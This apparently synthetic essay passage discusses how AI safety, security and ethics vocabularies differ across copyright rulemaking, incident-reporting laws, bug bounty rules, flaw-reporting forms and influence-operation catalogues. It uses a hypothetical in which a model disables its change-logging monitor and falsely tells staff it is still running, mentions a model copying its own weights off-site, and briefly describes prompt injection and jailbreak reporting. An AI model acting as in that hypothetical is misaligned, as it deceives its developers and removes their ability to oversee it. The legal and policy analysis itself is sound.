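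IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzanne Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, also said an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problems. The headline uses the term "security research exemption", although the applicants had sought the exemption because their research was not limited to security.

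The applicants could reply that the absence of known abandoned projects proves little, because researchers who fear being sued don't usually publicize studies they never began. More than 350 researchers and other professionals had signed an open letter about the legal risks, and NTIA accepted their statements as evidence. NTIA also disagreed with the Register about jailbreaks that get a model to reveal a system prompt its developer trained it to keep secret. NTIA thought this would be circumvention. The Register accepted that applicants need not always produce examples of threatened lawsuits. But because she doubted that section 1201 applied at all, she wanted either an objective reason to fear it or evidence that it had held research back. She added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal.

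The distinction between security research and other research could still matter where a researcher has to bypass actual technical protection, such as encryption. Suppose a hospital buys a device with an encrypted AI model inside it. A researcher who gets round the encryption to look for a security flaw may be able to rely on the existing exemption. A colleague who does the same to find out whether the device works worse for women probably can't. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar point about encryption. The law would treat the two researchers differently because of the word "security", but nobody has misread the word, and the applicants gave no example of the law stopping such a project.

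The center, whose staff include the council's founder, treated the refusal as partly good news, and its summary describes slightly more protection for researchers than the ruling gives. It lists "prompt injection" beside jailbreak prompts among the methods that do not violate section 1201. The Register had discussed jailbreak prompts, in research where a user tries to get past a model's guardrails. If a researcher instead plants instructions in emails to see whether a company's assistant will forward confidential files, the legal questions are different, and other laws against hacking may apply. The Register was also more tentative, mostly describing what was "unlikely" or did not appear to be the case on the evidence she had. No researcher is known to have got into trouble by relying on the summary, but treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as synonyms here could expose one to legal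 risk.

The next round of exemptions is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for the repair of medical devices. The security research exemption should therefore continue. The office has grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but the announcement does not name them, so it is unclear whether any covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

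In 2024 the Register of Copyrights invited AI researchers to reapply if they could show that section 1201 itself hindered their work. Documenting one project that stopped because a device was encrypted would probably help a new application more than finding a better word for "trustworthiness". For research on hosted chatbots, she suggested that Congress or other agencies with the right powers might act.

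### What counts as an incident

In ordinary cybersecurity, an incident is an event that compromises data or a computer service. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, defines it as an event that compromises their availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. An organisation must report an incident only if it is "significant", meaning that it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

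The new AI laws use "incident" to mean something else. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control of a model, death or injury from interference with or theft of a model's weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which it defines by the resulting harm.

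A hypothetical event shows how much these definitions differ. A developer uses its own model to repair software inside the company, and a monitor must record everything the model changes. To finish a job sooner, the model switches the monitor off and tells the staff that the monitor is still running. Engineers discover this on Monday, 1 March 2027. No outsider took part, and nobody was hurt. The last column of the table is an inference from the wording of each law.

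| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Is the event reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, so 16 March | Yes, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | A large developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, so about 4 March | Yes, on much the same condition |
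| EU, AI Act | The model's provider, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No, because none of the listed harms occurred |
| EU, NIS2 | A covered organisation, to its national authority or response team | A first warning within 24 hours, so 2 March, and a fuller one within 72 | Only if the missing records could cause severe disruption or considerable damage |

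California's condition is demanding. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in one of several ways, including by evading its developer's control. The engineers would have to decide whether a false statement about a monitor makes such a disaster materially more likely. Equally honest companies might disagree about whether to report the statement as a warning sign or treat it as a bug.

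Small changes to the story would change the answers. If the model had switched the monitor off without lying about it, California's deception category would not apply, and loss of control counts only when someone is killed or injured. If the model had lied to a bank that was using it, the deception category would probably not apply, because it covers deception of the developer. The bank would have no duty under SB 53, and the developer might never learn of the lie.

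If an AI model copied its own weights to a server outside the company, a security engineer would consider it about as serious as a breach can be. In California, it would not be reportable on that ground alone unless someone was killed or injured, and the same is true if a person steals the weights. The EU's code of practice is stricter. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly includes cases where a model takes its own weights.

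New York's legislature first passed a wider definition. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. It could have covered the model that switched off its monitor without lying. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that brought the definition close to California's. This changed what companies must report, but it was a political choice, and there is no sign that anyone had misunderstood the first version.

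Ordinary cyber rules do not require an attacker. A flood that destroys a data centre can be an incident under NIS2. If the model had gone on to disable a hospital's records, the hospital would probably have to send a first warning within 24 hours, whoever or whatever was responsible. The hospital would have to indicate in the warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Because nobody told the model to attack, an official might reasonably answer no, and the authority might then classify the event with power cuts and faulty updates. If a patient had died as a result, the two American laws and the AI Act would also apply, and the developer and the hospital would send separate reports on the same event to different offices.

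A company could also fail to file a required report because of how its staff use the word "incident". Its security team may open an incident file only when data or a service has been compromised. The team might leave a model's lie to the researchers, who may not usually file incident reports. No such failure is documented, and New York's rule has not yet taken effect. A company can reduce the risk with little effort by giving both teams a list of the events each law covers, without asking them to agree on what an incident is.

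The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also covers events that fall short of a serious incident. If a "near miss" suggests that a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, the signatory has to reassess its safety framework. If it then updates the framework, it has to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The office could therefore learn indirectly, some time after the event, that a model had switched off its monitor.

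The drafters also recognised that reports are hard to write after an incident, because the relevant information is scattered and staff or software may have overwritten it. They expect companies to keep track of it before anything goes wrong, and state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The imaginary company has a further difficulty because the model switched off the monitor that would have recorded the model's next actions.

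## Work between the fields and attempts at a shared vocabulary

Researchers cannot set definitions for one another as a legislature can for everyone it regulates, so people who want the fields to share a vocabulary have proposed glossaries, new terms and common reporting forms. They usually start from the complaint that the fields work separately.

### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is a large study of collaboration across a neighbouring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies bias, accountability and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. A paper counted as pure safety or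 pure ethics if all its keywords came from one of the two lists. Only 609 papers (9.5%) matched keywords from both.

They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined people from the same camp. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. If the safety and ethics labels had been randomly assigned in the same network, the figure would have been 21.5%.

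The method produces some of this separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors' labels are partly based on the same papers. Two people who wrote two safety papers together and nothing else, for example, must both count as safety researchers. Assigning labels at random removes this similarity, so the real network looks more divided by comparison. The gap is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. More than half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both lists.

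Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps extremely fragile, but most of the fragility seems to come from how co-authorship works, with a few prolific people connecting many others. They base the claim on the best-connected 1% of authors, who lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was 52.9% with random labels. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, it fell to zero in the real network and in both kinds of randomised network.

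The study covers the other fields even less. Its twelve conferences include a small one on secure machine learning but none on general computer security or disinformation.

The separation between the camps does not show that their different vocabularies caused it. Roytburg and Miller describe two disputes that better definitions would not end. Some ethics researchers think that work on future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms, and some engineers find ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a system. The camps also have separate conferences, departments and funding sources. People who rarely meet tend to develop different vocabularies, so the separation may have caused the mismatch in words.

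Practitioners have complained more directly about the words. In a 2023 blog post, *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, Thacker wrote that "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI red teaming" each meant different things to different people. He said that learners could not find material on a subject, job applicants could not tell what a role involved, and people could not tell which Discord or Slack group to join. His account is plausible and he works in the field, but he does not name anyone who missed a job or a piece of research because of the confusion.

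Thacker's remedy is to make "AI security" the umbrella term, with safety, alignment and red teaming beneath it. Bengio and colleagues use "safety" as the broad term, while Lin and colleagues put the two side by side. A newcomer who learned Thacker's scheme would still have to learn the others. His narrower terms seem more useful because they name the thing at risk. "AI application security", for example, concerns weaknesses in software built around a model, and "AI model security" concerns theft of the model and poisoning of its data.

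### Reports that fit no team

The clearest practical difficulty is knowing whom to tell when an outsider finds something wrong with a model. Technology companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws through programmes called bug bounties. Three large AI developers exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their main public programmes, but they direct jailbreak reports to different places.

| Rules | A jailbreak that produces harmful text | Planted instructions that make an AI agent leak a user's data |
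|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Out of scope; the finder should write to a separate email address | Not mentioned by name |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Out of scope, except in private campaigns on chosen harms | In scope of the safety programme if it works at least half the time |
| Google, October 2025 | Out of scope; the finder should use the feedback function in the product | In scope as a leak of sensitive data |

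Anthropic limits its programme to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". OpenAI (2026) has two public programmes, one for security and one for safety and abuse, and its staff may move reports between them. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google prefers people to report harmful content through the feedback function because it records details, such as the model version, that the safety teams need for diagnosis and retraining. Dividing the work in these ways is reasonable because the people who repair servers usually cannot retrain models.

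Suppose a researcher finds one prompt that makes the chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give instructions for a dangerous chemical. She would have to email Anthropic, find out whether OpenAI had a suitable private campaign, and use the feedback function in Google's product. If she told only one company, the other two might never learn of it.

The companies do value some jailbreaks. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biological safety challenge. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional critical findings in the security programme can earn a base payment of up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. The jailbreaks OpenAI excludes include those that make a model rude or get it to return information that is easy to find with a search engine.

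Anthropic uses "vulnerability" in both a narrow and a broad sense. The public rules for one of its vulnerability programmes exclude jailbreaks. But Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for certain jailbreaks of an unreleased system, and defined a universal jailbreak as a "vulnerability" that consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures across many topics.

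The narrower meaning of "vulnerability" could affect a researcher's legal position. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its policy. In the same policy, it asks people to report jailbreaks but excludes jailbreaks from the programme. It doesn't say whether jailbreaking a model in order to report the jailbreak counts as looking for a vulnerability, and so whether the promise applies. Anthropic could clarify this by adding a sentence to the policy, and nobody is known to have got into trouble over it.

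OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents combines the two fields' ideas of evidence. It requires an attack to work at least half the time, which looks like an experimenter's test of reliability. But a security engineer would consider a system seriously flawed even if an attack worked only four times in ten, because an attacker can send the same malicious email to many people.

Press summaries can add to the confusion. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were all out of scope, but then listed in-scope attacks that included changing a victim's account or leaking private data, which prompt injections often do. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them, sending only content violations elsewhere. A researcher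 who read only SecurityWeek's first statement might discard a report eligible for a reward of up to $20,000.

### Reporting flaws

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed a system for reporting "flaws", a category broader than security vulnerabilities. According to MIT News, which summarised an article in Wired, they wanted standard reports, support from large companies for outsiders who disclose flaws, and a way to share flaws between developers.

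Longpre and colleagues (2026) developed this into a working form, also called FLARE-AI. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. This definition would cover a hiring model that marks down women's applications, a chatbot that gives weapon instructions and an email assistant that obeys a stranger. A researcher reporting a flaw doesn't need to show that anyone attacked the system.

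Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some systems accepted only vulnerabilities, some only incidents, and some both. Their forms ranged from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know about existing channels, and several asked where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. Participants' accounts suggest that work gets duplicated or lost, though the study includes no example of a flaw that stayed unrepaired because someone misread a term.

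The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Software uses the first two answers to classify the report and choose the remaining questions. The third question directs people to specialised guidance, because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime. The reporter needs to know only what happened, not whether a security engineer would call it a vulnerability.

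Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and they define a vulnerability in exactly the same words. The difference is that the first is a safety engineer's term and the second a security professional's. Psychologists would call this a jangle, since two names refer to one thing. The paper's reporting form separates the two more clearly by asking about bad intent. The definition of "incident" includes policy violations, but the form asks only about harm. If a model switched off its monitor and nobody was hurt, the event would meet the definition, but the reporter would answer no.

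A broader term also leaves open what counts as a flaw. Somebody has to decide which policies are "implicit", and a user and a developer may disagree about whether a chatbot's political answer violates one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour. Their form can get such a complaint to the right people, but the company still decides whether to act on it.

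In July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of a system for reporting AI flaws, which at that stage delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) said that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If so, the lack of a permanent fix for jailbreaking in general is a poor reason to ignore individual reports.

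### What disinformation researchers borrowed

People can borrow across fields without agreeing on every term, as they did with DISARM, the catalogue of influence techniques, which descends from two computer security tools. Engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published one of them, the cyber kill chain, in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, from studying the target to taking or destroying what the attacker came for. An attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

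MITRE's ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Under each tactic are numbered techniques for achieving it. Analysts can then record the procedure, meaning how a particular group carried out a technique. Two companies that have had no contact can use the numbers to find out that the same sort of attacker has targeted both.

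In 2019 a working group that included Sara-Jayne Terp adapted this format for disinformation and called it AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques). AMITT later merged with a related version to become DISARM. The red part of DISARM divides an influence operation into planning, preparation, execution and assessment, with tactics and numbered techniques under each.

For example, an operator might pick a town with a disputed election, set up a false local news site, create accounts that pose as residents and have them all share one story. An analyst would record each step under its own technique. If another analyst found the same combination in a different country, the two analysts could compare the cases even if the languages and stories had nothing in common. Analysts can exchange these records in a data format that security teams already use to record hacking.

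The transfer worked partly because people moved between the fields along with the tools. Terp knew security engineering, and Eric Hutchins, who co-wrote the original kill chain, later helped write a version for online operations while at Meta. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams could use ATT&CK in a similar way, to study how adversaries behave and decide which weaknesses to address first.

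The borrowed idea of a chain with breakable links is less useful for influence operations than for intrusions. Removing a false news site may not stop an influence operation, because the operator can post the story elsewhere and sincere readers may already be sharing it.

Success is also harder to observe in influence operations than in hacking, since an operator may use 20 techniques and persuade nobody. A count of techniques measures the operator's activity, so a policy maker who used it to gauge the threat would overrate clumsy campaigns that leave many traces.

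Public debate has no owner who can say which activity is unauthorised. Charities and political parties divide audiences into groups, buy advertisements and make memes, so finding these techniques in a campaign doesn't show wrongdoing. The analyst still needs evidence of deception or hidden coordination.

The name DISARM has since acquired a second meaning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chat interface called DISARM, short for "Disclosing Incentives and Strategies to Aid Resistance to Manipulation". The interface labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, using the 17 tactics in the PUPPET taxonomy, which include flattery and appeals to authority. Because both projects concern manipulation, a reader who knows the older DISARM could easily suppose that the labels come from its catalogue.

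Smith and colleagues also tested how consistently people could apply the labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies. Their agreement was only between 0.352 and 0.486, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106. People who share a list of terms may therefore still apply them differently. Labels for visible actions, such as creating a false news site, may be easier to apply than labels for flattery.

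### Glossaries, new words and longer sentences

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is the most official attempt at a common language for AI security. It includes a glossary and classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The classification makes it more useful than an alphabetical list, because two people who disagree about whether an attack is "poisoning" can at least check whether the attacker tampered with the training data.

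The taxonomy is a limited remedy for the wider problem. It assumes an attacker, so it is little use for studying models that harm people by accident or propagandists who use a model as its developer intended. Its use is voluntary, and earlier versions stay in circulation after a revision. NIST changed how it classified jailbreaking between 2024 and 2025, so two engineers citing different versions can classify it differently.

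*AI Security Priorities* proposes a "living" glossary that editors would keep updating. Entries would give usage examples and common confusions. Where communities use a term differently, the entry would record each meaning and its context. The agenda also suggests surveys of how people use key terms, and workshops whose published results would include disagreements as well as agreements. Other proposed projects would look for ambiguous terms in AI laws and prepare guides for journalists and policy makers.

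A survey would be a sensible first step because it could show which confusions are common. Workshops would probably help attendees more than people who only read the results, because attendees can ask each other questions.

The agenda's ranking is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Experts rated each proposal's importance from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. To get a cost-effectiveness score, they divided the average by the product of the estimated effort and one more than the number of existing projects. The taxonomy scored 0.51 for cost-effectiveness and averaged 15.20 for importance, lower than 16 of the 20 proposals in the detailed table.

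The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with a panel of ten experts, in which one gave the taxonomy a 5, five gave it a 4, two gave it a 3 and two gave it a 2. If the expert who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, its average importance would have fallen to 6.2 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.21, and it would have dropped out of the top ten. Most of these experts thought clearer terms would be useful, but they did not treat vocabulary as one of the field's largest problems.

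Another remedy is to give each meaning of a word its own term, as in the proposal for a separate Chinese term for security. This works best when people already agree that there are two things and only need names for them. The EU drafters who wrote "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" had that agreement, and they also controlled the document that would use the new term. A blogger or a professor has to persuade thousands of people to change the words they use. If only some of them do, the old word keeps both meanings and the new one becomes another term to learn.

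Writers can also state the attacker, the target and the harm each time, without redefining any terms. Instead of reporting that "red teaming found no vulnerabilities", a company could write: "For two weeks, six testers who could only type prompts tried to make the assistant reveal another customer's files. None succeeded." An official could then see that nobody had tested for bias or tried to break into the servers. If there was no attacker, the writer should say so and describe the conditions under which the harm occurred.

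Any writer can adopt this remedy today without a committee's approval. However, it doesn't help with Thacker's complaint, because people don't search job sites with two-sentence descriptions. Databases also need short categories so that people can count entries. Labels help readers find a document, but readers need the longer description before they act on it.

### When to standardise

The case for standard terms is strongest where people have to combine records. One jailbreak may work on many companies' models, and a developer can check its own model sooner if its staff and software can interpret the first report. Researchers who want to know whether incidents are becoming more common need databases that count the same kinds of events from year to year. Zhao's argument about *anquan* applies here too, since ambiguity is harder to remove once it is in forms and databases.

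*AI Security Priorities* also makes the main argument against hurrying, which is that standardising too early can suppress a valuable diversity of approaches. Its own history of "AI security" supports this. Early work focused on poisoned data and inputs that fool classifiers, and assumed that models were narrow components doing bounded tasks. The agenda now uses the term for protecting model weights, using AI in cyber defence and containing agents that might attack the computers they run on. If the term had been standardised in the early years, funders and students might have thought that these subjects belonged to other fields.

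A standard can also settle a dispute by adopting one side's definition. If a committee defined "AI safety" as the prevention of catastrophe, researchers on bias might lose access to grants and conferences that use the term. If the definition covered every harm, people worried about loss of control might find the money divided among too many topics. Neither group would have misunderstood the other. The agenda recommends that editors document such disagreements rather than try to remove them by definition.

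The two arguments apply to different things, so a reader can accept most of both. Developers can standardise the fields of a report, such as the model version, how the finder gained access and whether anyone was hurt, without agreeing on the boundary between safety and security. The museum at Berkeley worked in much this way, using strict forms while leaving ideas loosely defined, and FLARE-AI's form could play the same role in AI. When a repair or a legal duty depends on a technical term, such as "prompt injection", that term needs a definition with a date and a version number. Broad names for disciplines can probably stay loose, as long as nobody uses them to state a test result.

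### Testing the remedies on readers

Supporters of a glossary usually assume that better definitions will help readers understand more. *AI Security Priorities* recommends projects that test this assumption by measuring comprehension across different audiences.

Longpre and colleagues tested their wording on security researchers, who used prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers pointed out ambiguous terms, which the team then changed. This is a good way to find bad questions, but it doesn't show that the finished form produces better reports than older forms do. Longpre and colleagues leave that comparison, including any effect on how many people report flaws, to future research.

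Smith and colleagues ran a larger experiment, though with ordinary users rather than professionals reading one another's work. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. About half used the interface that labelled and explained the chatbot's tactics, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of the rest, who used an ordinary chat window.

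That is a large effect, but it is unclear how much of it came from the labels. The same people also saw a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the interface disclosed the chatbot's hidden incentives. A plain warning might have produced much of the effect. The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the chatbot's record of which tactic it had chosen. A real interface would have to infer the tactic from the text, which the researchers' language model could barely do.

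The 12 people in their earlier interviews used short labels placed directly under the chatbot's messages, and opened fuller explanations when they wanted them. They rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation, and some found it overwhelming. The group was small and came from the researchers' own networks, but the result suggests that a glossary definition printed next to a claim will help more people than one on a separate website.

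A direct study of professionals would not be difficult. Researchers could give security engineers, AI developers and officials a short account of a product test in one of three versions: one with the usual terms, one with a glossary attached, and one that stated the attacker, the target and the harm. They could ask each reader what the testers had and had not tried, and whether a hospital should buy the product. The last question matters most, because a reader who can define "red teaming" may still approve a chatbot that nobody has tested for leaks of patients' records.
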